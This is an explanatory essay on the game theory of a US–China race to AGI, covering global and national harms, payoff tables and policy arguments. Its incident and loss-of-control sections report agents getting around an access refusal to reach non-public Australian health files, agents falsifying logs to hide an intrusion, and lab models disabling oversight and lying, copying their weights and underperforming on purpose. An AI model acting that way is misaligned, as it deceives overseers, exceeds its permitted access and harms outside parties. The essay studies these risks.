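# Global and national harms in a race to build artificial general intelligence

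## Externalities, races and the games used to describe them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the thinking that people do in economic and military work. Technology companies, mainly in the United States and China, are trying to build it, and both governments now treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some of the harms that could result, such as permanently losing the ability to correct an AI system, would affect every country, including the one whose haste caused them, while others would affect only the country that comes second.

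Scholars dispute whether shared hazards give rival governments a reason to slow down. Some argue that when a danger threatens everyone, restraint is in each government's own interest. Others reply that losing to the rival would be worse than the danger. A third, more pessimistic view is that a shared catastrophe deters nobody, since a country that holds back alone falls behind and may remove little of the risk. The dispute uses a few terms from economics and from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

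### AGI, superintelligence and the two racers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the American policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as AI that can take the place of human cognition on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant field, and adds that there is no agreed definition.

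Officials use the term "superintelligence" even more loosely. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that "superintelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's preferred name for the technology. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, by the American broadcaster VOA, defines SI as what people commonly call AI. A US–China dialogue on "superintelligence" may therefore be about ordinary AI.

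A rivalry is a race only if it has a defined finish, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*, so countries that compete over GDP are not in a race. People usually define the finish line for AGI as a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. If no such advantage is available, losing is much less frightening. Racing means sacrificing some safety to develop AI as fast as possible. Restraint means either pausing (stopping development) or pacing (advancing no faster than safety work allows).

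Most writers describe a race between two states. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) deal with competition "particularly between the United States and China". Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has more than two powers, but defend the simplification because few places have the computing infrastructure and talent. Abraham and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the two countries are identical and that each government steers its own companies, although they acknowledge several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers.

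According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's analysis, the case for an American race assumes that someone else, usually China, is already racing or likely to start. Otherwise, the United States has no urgent reason to race.

### Externalities, global harms and national harms

An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a decision-maker does not take into account. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an International Monetary Fund explainer, gives the standard example of a polluter. A factory owner weighs the direct cost of production against the profit, but leaves out the neighbours' medical bills and the tourism lost to the smoke. The cost to society exceeds the owner's private cost, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner paid the full cost. Externalities can also be positive. A firm's research adds to knowledge that benefits others, and firms left to themselves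 do too little research.

Economists have two classic remedies for externalities, and both are weak between states. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they do to others. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes bargain instead. For example, a landlord might pay a polluter to cut back and recover the money in higher rents, leaving both better off. A tax needs an authority above the parties, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the premise that international politics has none. Helbling notes that bargaining is unlikely to work when nobody can confirm that the polluter did what it promised. Between states, this is the problem of verification, which means checking that another state keeps to an agreement.

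*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) applies the idea to technological competition between great powers, where a new technology often brings private benefits but spreads its risks broadly. The resulting harms can be global or national. A global harm affects all states, whichever of them caused it, just as greenhouse gases warm the emitter's climate along with everyone else's. A national harm affects one state or bloc and spares, or even benefits, its rival, as when the rival gains a decisive advantage. Roussel and colleagues class loss of control (advanced AI acting against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot correct) as a "public cost" because it threatens both the developer and its rival.

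The distinction between national and global harms matters to a government that cares only about itself. Such a government can ignore a national harm to its rival, but it can ignore only the part of a global harm that falls on others. It still has to weigh its own share, which could be large enough to stop it from racing.

### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Whether it stops may depend on what the rival is doing. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than alone. Both going to the first shop is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second, because a friend who left alone would be worse off. The theory does not predict which shop they will choose.

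The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and it is bad for both players. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two suspects apart and offers each freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. In a race, each side likewise does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to both racing. Each side ranks racing alone first, then both holding back, then both racing, and holding back alone last.

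If the first two places in that ranking are swapped, the result is a trust game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. It is also called the assurance game or the stag hunt, after a fable of Rousseau's in which hunters catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. There are two equilibria, one where everybody hunts the stag and one where everybody hunts rabbits. All the hunters prefer the first, but they can still fail to reach it. Jervis observes that a hunter makes the others more likely to defect just by voicing doubts about them, which makes his own defection more reasonable. (Economists also use "trust game" for a different game, in which one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back.) Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the stag hunt a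 "trust dilemma" and argue that it fits a US–China race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

When two players each have two choices, there are four possible outcomes, and leaving one out can determine which choice looks best. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. Nicholson considered three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage; and if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. He favoured the railway without mentioning the fourth outcome, in which neither side built.

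### One race, three catastrophes

An invented race can illustrate all four outcomes. Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to race or hold, without seeing the other's choice. Racing reduces a state's payoff by 2. A state that races alone also gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If both race, the gains cancel, much as they would have for Nicholson's two railways. Racing also brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each victim loses 100, an average loss of 10. If both hold, each gets 0. The tables give A's result first and B's second. They differ only in whom the catastrophe harms and how the risk grows with the number of racers.

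In table (a), a catastrophe caused by one racer harms only the other. An example would be a hastily built cyberweapon that wrecks the rival's power grid and nothing else.

| (a) Strikes only the rival | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −20, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −20 | −12, −12 |

A state racing alone gets 10 − 2 = 8. Its rival loses 10 by falling behind and another 10, on average, from the catastrophe. If both race, each loses 2, plus an average of 10 from the risk the other creates, for a total of −12. If B holds, A gets 8 by racing and 0 by holding. If B races, A gets −12 by racing and −20 by holding. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and get −12 each, although each would get 0 if both held.

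In table (b), the catastrophe harms both states, and each state that races adds 10 percentage points to the risk. This represents a case with two separate programmes, either of which could lose control of its system.

| (b) Strikes both, each racer adds risk | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −20 | −22, −22 |

The lone racer now also suffers the catastrophe it causes, so its payoff is 10 − 2 − 10 = −2. If both states race, the risk is 20% and each gets −22. Holding is better whether B holds (0 against −2) or races (−20 against −22), so both states hold without needing a treaty or trust in each other. (Two strictly independent 10% chances combine to 19%, which would make the payoff −21 when both race, and holding would still be better.) Roussel and colleagues find a region of their own model where both states also pause, and call it "Safe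 Harmony".

In table (c), the catastrophe again harms both, but the risk is 10% whether one or both race. Perhaps the first rushed system creates the risk and a second doesn't add to it.

| (c) Strikes both, risk fixed at 10% | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |
| **A races** | −2, −20 | −12, −12 |

These payoffs make a trust game, because A does better to hold if B holds (0 against −2) and to race if B races (−12 against −20). The shared harm in Abraham and colleagues' basic model has the same structure, since it falls on both countries once either accelerates and does not grow when both do.

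One comparison explains all three results. Apart from the catastrophe, racing is always worth 8 to a state, because it either wins 10 or prevents a loss of 10, and reduces the payoff by 2 either way. A self-interested state weighs that 8 only against the expected loss from catastrophe that its own racing adds for itself. This added loss is 0 in table (a) and 10 in table (b), whatever the rival does. In table (c), it is 10 if the rival holds and 0 if the rival is already racing, since the danger is there anyway.

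Knowing who is harmed is not enough to tell which game two states are playing. The same parties are harmed in tables (b) and (c), but holding is the safe choice in one and a gamble in the other. The externality does not identify the game either, because a lone racer imposes a loss of exactly 20 on its rival in all three tables. The game also depends on whether a state's own racing adds to the danger, and on how large the catastrophe would be. If the catastrophe in table (b) were 60 instead of 100, each racer would add only 6 to its own expected losses, less than the 8 it gains by racing. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even though the harm strikes everybody.

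Suppose that in table (c) A thinks B will hold with probability *q*. Holding gives A −20(1 − *q*) on average, and racing gives −2*q* − 12(1 − *q*). Holding is therefore better only if A is more than 80% sure that B will hold, even though both states do best when both hold. A state that has no idea what its rival will do, and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, will race (−7 against −10). The Stanford Encyclopedia calls an equilibrium that does better under these even odds "risk-dominant". Jervis treats the fear of being exploited, of holding while the other side arms, as central to the problem. The example supports this, because if the payoff from holding alone were −14 instead of −20, A would need to be just over 50% sure.

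Seeing the rival's move helps more in a trust game than in a prisoner's dilemma. If B chooses after watching A, then in a trust game A holds back from racing and B does the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma B races even after seeing A hold back. Repetition can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely and can punish cheating, though Abraham and colleagues stress that AGI arrives only once and ends the game.

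The numbers in such tables represent what governments believe, and two governments' beliefs may differ. If A thinks the catastrophe is a fantasy, it considers only the 8 and races. If B believes table (c) and knows what A believes, B races too, because −12 is better than −20, although it would have held against a rival that shared its fears. If B believes table (b), it holds and gets −20.

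## Which harms of a race cross borders

In tables (b) and (c) above, a catastrophe harms both states equally. Real harms are less evenly shared. A contagious disease spreads across borders on its own, a cyberattack may stay within its target's network, and a coup in the winning country harms that country's own citizens.

Six harms come up repeatedly in writing on the AGI race: loss of control, AI-aided pandemics, cyberattacks, war between the racers, domination by the winner, and concentration of power inside the winning state. They differ in who suffers and in how racing affects their likelihood.

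### Loss of control, pandemics and cyberattacks

Loss of control could spread across borders because AI systems are software, and a sufficiently capable one could copy itself onto computers in other countries. The country that trained the original would have no special protection from the copies.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who favour racing can't easily dismiss the danger to the country that races. The case for racing assumes a system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces. If its makers lost control of it, their own country's armed forces could not stop it either.

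They also think a race makes this outcome more likely. A decisive advantage requires a system that outclasses every rival military and every other advanced AI, which suggests a sudden jump in capability. Methods of control that worked before the jump may fail after it, and engineers would have little time to devise new ones. Competition also draws money and staff away from safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers can use each generation of systems for only half as long, so they make less progress on safety at every level of capability. Safety tests are also much less useful when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result.

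An AI-aided pandemic would normally start with someone who wanted to cause one. AI can explain laboratory procedures and help when they go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. It is less clear how much this help matters in practice. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill is still a serious obstacle, and studies comparing people who used AI with people who had only the internet gave mixed results.

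If someone released a contagious pathogen with an AI's help, the country whose company trained the AI would be as exposed as any other. A toxin such as ricin does not pass from person to person, so the same kind of help could cause either global or local harm.

Racing adds to this danger mainly through haste and leaks. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Miles Brundage notes that companies used to hold back some finished models for months but now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks. He argues that a terrorist group needs only a "good enough" model, not the best one, and he expects such models to spread faster than effective safeguards. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

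Cyberattacks are harder to classify. An attacker can pick a target, as in the earlier example of a weapon that wrecks only the rival's power grid, but much of the world relies on the same software and, increasingly, the same AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw could cause failures in several sectors at once. The report leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Competition also tempts companies to neglect security, and Brundage warns that a state could steal an advanced system and use it more recklessly than its makers would have.

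### War, domination and power inside the winning state

A race could start a war before anyone has built AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state that sees a rival nearing a decisive advantage, perhaps one that would cancel its own nuclear deterrent, may attack the rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can. It might expect a limited strike to lead only to a limited war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Secrecy can stop the rival's spies from stealing the system and erasing the lead, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

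War could also begin by accident. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI might help a state find its enemy's missiles and submarines. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike is more likely to treat an ambiguous signal as an attack.

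Other contributors to the Perry World House and RAND collection are less sure. James Fearon argues that AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, because no state could test one under real conditions and the defender can use decoys, randomise its movements and disconnect systems from networks. Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs, so an attack that is not technically feasible could still provoke a war. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might be safer, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals have. But her argument depends on states revealing their capabilities, and she concedes that a state that does so may lose out to one that hides them.

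Domination by the winner is the clearest national harm, and its victims would include countries that never took part in the race.

Racing may not make domination more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a decisive advantage may depend on being far ahead. For example, AI at a hypothetical capability level of 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A close race could therefore increase the risk of an accident while leaving neither side able to dominate. This matters because the case for racing depends mainly on how much a government should fear defeat.

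Power could also become concentrated inside the winning state. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and Katzke and Futerman think a coup would become much more likely. Racing increases the risk because it favours secrecy and leaves little time for public debate or political oversight. The harm would be an externality within a single country, because the winning state's citizens would bear it while some of the officials who decided to race might benefit. If the winning state also dominated the world, the same small group would rule everyone else too.

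The table sorts the six harms by who would bear them.

| Harm | Who bears it | How widely states share it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Everyone in the worst cases; in lesser ones, whoever relies on the affected systems | Fully at the extreme |
| AI-aided pandemic | People in all countries, especially those with weak health systems | Widely but unequally |
| Cyberattack | The target, and others that use the same software or AI | Anywhere from one state to many |
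| War between the racers | Both racers, and many others if the war is nuclear | Fully between the racers, less predictably beyond them |
| Domination by the winner | The losing racer and states outside the race | The winner escapes it |
| Concentration of power | The winner's own citizens | The rival escapes it, unless the winner also dominates abroad |

### Why sharing depends on severity

No country would survive human extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observes that there can be no states or nations without humanity. Even a government that cares only about national survival therefore has a reason to fear extinction.

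Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral damage. A hundred million deaths would be about 1.2% of the world's population, and most of them could occur in one region, so a disaster can be catastrophic by this standard and still leave some countries largely intact.

A catastrophe that threatens both states may deter only the more fragile one from racing. In the invented race from table (b), suppose state A has better hospitals, larger stockpiles and more robust networks than B, so that A would lose only 40 in a catastrophe while B would still lose 100. Apart from the catastrophe, racing is worth 8 to each state, as before. Each racer adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so A's own racing adds only 4 to A's expected losses, and A races whatever B does. B's racing would still add 10 to B's expected losses, so B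 holds. A ends up with 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, and B with −20.

A would make the same choice if it merely believed it was resilient. The International AI Safety Report treats resilience, such as stronger infrastructure and better preparation for new threats, as a useful part of managing AI risks. It may well be, but preparations that only one racer can afford could also lead that racer to expect less harm to itself from racing.

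### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents in 2026 caused harm outside the company that built the AI, and one of them crossed a border. In June, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) from the American company OpenAI entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the agent's request for information was refused, it found a way around the refusal and opened files that were not public.

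The damage appears to have been slight. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than patients' records. The model also used three other Australian government websites, but only to read public information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

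OpenAI's delay in telling Australia is more troubling. The company learned of the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it sent a message to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. Australia's systems had failed to detect the intrusion. Emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

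VOA cites a Reuters report that, in the other incident, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the immediate victim was a separate company in the developer's own country.

Neither event came close to a catastrophe. To cause a loss of control, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and prevent people from stopping it. The Australian Medicare agent got past an access restriction while looking for answers to questions about health spending. The false logs at Hugging Face come closer to evading oversight, but people discovered the attack and could respond to it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described a more serious accident to VOA, in which an unintended AI cyberattack shuts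 down a hospital, but even that would be a local disaster.

The incidents are better evidence about who bears the consequences of a mistake. OpenAI chose to train the agent, and an Australian agency that had no part in the decision had to deal with the result. The incidents are weak evidence about racing, because a company without serious competitors could have made the same mistake.

### The dispute over loss of control

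According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about whether losing control of AI could plausibly lead to outcomes as severe as human extinction. Sceptics argue either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The two sides differ over what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against people's intentions, and how much access people will give them.

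Laboratory experiments give some support to the worried side. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

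The settings were artificial, though, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require several abilities to work together over a long period. The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not do this, but it covers evidence published before December 2025, and AI agents have improved since then. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, similarly describes recent experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about particular abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control.

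The sceptics' trust in monitoring looks less justified than it did. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. OpenAI also did not notice the Medicare breach for at least a month, although catching an agent on a statistics portal may have been a lower priority than watching for a system trying to escape.

Katzke and Futerman do not estimate the probability. They argue that anyone who expects AI to defeat great powers should also expect an uncontrolled AI to be disastrous. A sceptic who thinks AI will never be that powerful can reject both ideas, but then has little reason to race. The argument is weaker against someone who thinks AI will be both immensely powerful and easy to control. Their reply to that view is that a sudden jump in capability would outpace methods of control, which is plausible but untested.

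Much of the case for shared danger depends on this dispute. If the sceptics are right, pandemics and war still threaten both racers, but a confident government may expect to survive a pandemic and deter a war.

### States outside the race

Most countries have no realistic chance of building AGI first. The International AI Safety Report cites an estimate that 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Other countries still face much of the danger from a race between the two. Neither the United States nor China has a selfish reason to consider those countries' losses, and those countries have no leading programme they could restrain to reduce the danger.

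An American ally might share in the benefits if the United States won the race, but a country with important chip factories might become a target. Katzke and Futerman list such factories among the things a worried rival could attack.

Australia's response to the Medicare breach shows how limited a bystander's options can be. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in New York, and his government set up a task force to investigate. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September might not help a country in Australia's position. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China.

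Outside states have some say in assessing the danger. The governments at the first AI Safety Summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Liming Zhu of Australia's national science agency sat on its advisory panel (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025, updated 2026). The panel has nominees from more than 30 countries, but its influence on policy is indirect because the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The report warns that countries will find cross-border harms harder to manage without strong international coordination, but it also notes that coordination can restrict national sovereignty and take years to negotiate.

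The Singapore Consensus, named after another state outside the race, proposes a more modest step of setting common priorities for AI safety research.

### Benefits that cross borders

Safety research is the main benefit that racers could share. If American researchers publish a better way to detect deception in AI systems, Chinese developers can use it too. Even a purely self-interested United States would gain, because an uncontrolled Chinese system would endanger Americans. Research on possible medical uses of AI could also help people everywhere. An AI that finds flaws in widely used software lets the software's maintainers fix them for all users.

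Racing discourages this kind of sharing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers in a race have a reason to keep research secret so that competitors can't copy it. Some safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes AI more powerful or more dangerous. Attackers can use the same tools as defenders to find software flaws, and some alignment research may depend on access to the most advanced models.

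Warning signs may be easier to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests tracking abilities that could precede a loss of control, such as replicating without human help or resisting shutdown. Two rival governments could agree on which results should worry them, and each could test its own systems without handing over a model.

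## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

Several writers conclude that the United States and China each have a selfish reason not to race, because they share the danger. Most claim only that restraint benefits a country if its rival is restrained too. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further and argues that each state should refuse to build an AGI it cannot control, whatever the other does.

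### The premises of a race and what follows from them

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race already hold. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival (political scientists call this last idea defensive realism). A race makes little sense without both assumptions.

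The advantage would be decisive only if rivals had no time to catch up or interfere after the sudden jump in capability described above. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Otherwise, the loser could still threaten to destroy the winner's cities.

On these assumptions, a racing state would have to overcome three of the dangers already described: war with its rival, loss of control and a takeover at home. The United States could escape attack if China had not grasped what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to hide its progress, but the data centres would be enormous, and secrets leaked even from the Manhattan Project. China might hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead that let it slow down for safety.

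Even if the United States avoided a war and kept control of its system, a takeover at home might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. China's leaders would have a similar reason to fear whoever ran a Chinese project.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that if these dangers are more than negligible, both states would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and each would build it only if it expected the other to. That makes the situation a trust game. Their argument depends only on a state's ordinary wish to survive. Governments need not put humanity first, as the physicist Arthur Compton did when he said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than take the chance that the first atomic test would burn off the atmosphere.

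In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it shows a different game, in which holding back is always better.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will, compared with 80% in table (c) above.

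The gap between 11% and 80% comes from the different payoffs, and nobody has measured either set. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument for policy readers, reasonably argues that states can tolerate less reliable verification when racing has worse consequences. If each state lost 1,000 instead of 100 in the catastrophe in table (c), 8% confidence would be enough.

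Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which their conclusion fails. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks that building it would carry a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control. The United States will then build superintelligence, because 10% is less than 20%, even though doing so risks everyone's life.

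The example leaves out war and a takeover at home. If those added a separate 10% chance of an equally bad result, the total risk of building would be 19%, and the choice would be nearly even. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse the original decision. The United States would then hold back because it trusted China to do the same, as in a trust game.

A state might build superintelligence even if its rival held back, because without a competitor it would not need to hurry. It could build slowly, test the system at each stage and avoid much of the danger that a race creates. The rival might still attack, and a small group might still seize power, but the risk of losing control would be lower. The state might therefore expect to do better by building slowly than by never building.

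Katzke and Futerman propose a narrow form of restraint. They think states could stop short of superintelligence and still compete in ordinary AI, and that the United States could keep its general lead in technology. The line may be hard to draw, because companies could reach superintelligence by steadily improving commercial products. But steady improvement would make a sudden, decisive lead less likely, which would weaken the reason to race.

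### Four versions of the payoffs

*Against racing to AGI* also ends with a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that represent the case for racing, then revise one outcome at a time. The table shows one state's payoffs at each stage.

| Argument added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
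| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing is sometimes better and never worse |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust game |

When both states race, the extra danger lowers each one's payoff from 2 to 1. This makes an agreement more valuable but does not change what either state should do, because a state still gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if its rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races.

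Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. If domination requires a very large lead, as they suggest, rivals could prevent it by stealing the model or sabotaging data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a lead, but it would also be harder to control, and a state that lost control of it would not have the advantage. They are right that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, since it gains nothing over restraint when the rival holds back. But it also loses nothing in that case, and it does better than restraint if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

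Only the last change gives a state a positive reason to hold back. The payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5 because the two states could agree on safety tests, work together on research and reduce the risk of war. The trust game therefore depends on cooperation. Two rivals that slowed down without talking to each other might get few of these benefits and remain at the previous stage.

The tables understate the case for restraint in another respect, because they include the added danger only where both states race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its system. If that possibility lowered the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2, the third row would already be a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. They warn readers to consider only the order of the numbers, so the tables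 cannot show how much trust a state would need.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival will race whatever the state does. They consider that case unrealistic, because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same and so can bring about the race it fears. They thought no race to AGI had begun when they wrote, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. The argument is weaker if governments have since committed themselves to racing.

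A restrained state could also influence a racing rival by offering an agreement or by threatening to sabotage the rival's most advanced projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements but are undecided about sabotage, because it could lead to nuclear escalation.

### What the fear of losing can and cannot do

The payoffs so far come from judgement, but they can be derived from a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the first AGI escapes its makers' control. If it escapes, each state loses *D*. If it stays under control, the winner gains *W* and the loser loses *L*, which is at least as large as *W*. Two racing states are equally likely to finish first, and only the first AGI affects the payoffs.

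| Outcome for one state | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| Race alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* |
| Hold back alone | −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* |
| Both race | (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD* |

Racing against a restrained rival is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*. This condition holds when the danger is low, making the game a prisoner's dilemma, but fails when the danger is high enough, making it a trust game.

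The loser's loss, *L*, does not appear in that condition, because a state whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. The common argument that a state must race whatever its rival does, because the rival's victory would be terrible, therefore fails in this model.

Fear of losing matters when the rival's behaviour is uncertain. Against a rival that races, racing is better than holding back by (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2, which is positive as long as there is any chance of controlling the AGI. A larger *L* makes holding back alone worse, so a frightened state needs more assurance that its rival will hold back too.

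### Tegmark's claim that each state would refuse alone

Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) describes competition for AGI as a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark's main premise is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that companies have mostly trained their models not to say harmful things, and that this training does not show what a much more capable system would try to do.

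Tegmark therefore expects the United States and China to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, before they reach any agreement. Once both had done so, they would have a reason to coordinate their rules and press other countries to follow. Both could still use what he calls "tool AI", which people can control and apply to particular purposes, such as developing drugs or driving cars. A company could deploy AGI only after giving a quantitative guarantee of its safety, much as regulators require the estimated risk of a reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year.

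Countries already regulate medicines and aircraft to protect their own people. But a country that grounds an unsafe aircraft does not risk being dominated by another country that lets it fly. Aircraft safety rules also protect a country's own passengers even if other countries have none, whereas an American ban on AGI would not protect Americans from a system that escaped in China.

In the model above, Tegmark's claim is strongest when *p* is 1. If any AGI is certain to escape, a state gains nothing by building it first, and refusing is never the worse choice. If there is even a small chance of control, a state that expects its rival to build does better to race. But refusing while the rival builds can still be the better choice if each project adds its own danger, as in table (b), because a second project would make things worse for the state that started it.

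Tegmark also argues that AGI would, for now, add little to what tool AI can provide. That may be true of medicine or transport, but it is harder to believe of military power, since he expects AGI to be capable of overthrowing every government. A government that could control such a system would gain a great deal from it. His case for refusing unilaterally therefore depends mainly on his belief that control is very unlikely, and a government that disagreed would still have a reason to build AGI.

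### What a small cut in risk is worth to one country

A much lower probability of disaster could still justify considerable restraint. American agencies put a money value on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If people would pay an average of $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 people would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life.

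The United States has about 340 million people. If restraint reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, the benefit to Americans at $13 million per life would be 340 million × $13 million × 0.001, or about $4.4 trillion. That is $13,000 per American. A government could reach this figure while ignoring everyone outside the country, who make up about 96% of the people at risk.

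The value placed on each life is the easiest input to check. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, says that American agencies routinely use $10 million or more. At $10 million, the benefit falls to $3.4 trillion. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts American GDP at around $86,000 per person, which implies a total of about $29 trillion. The benefit would therefore be between 12% and 15% of annual GDP.

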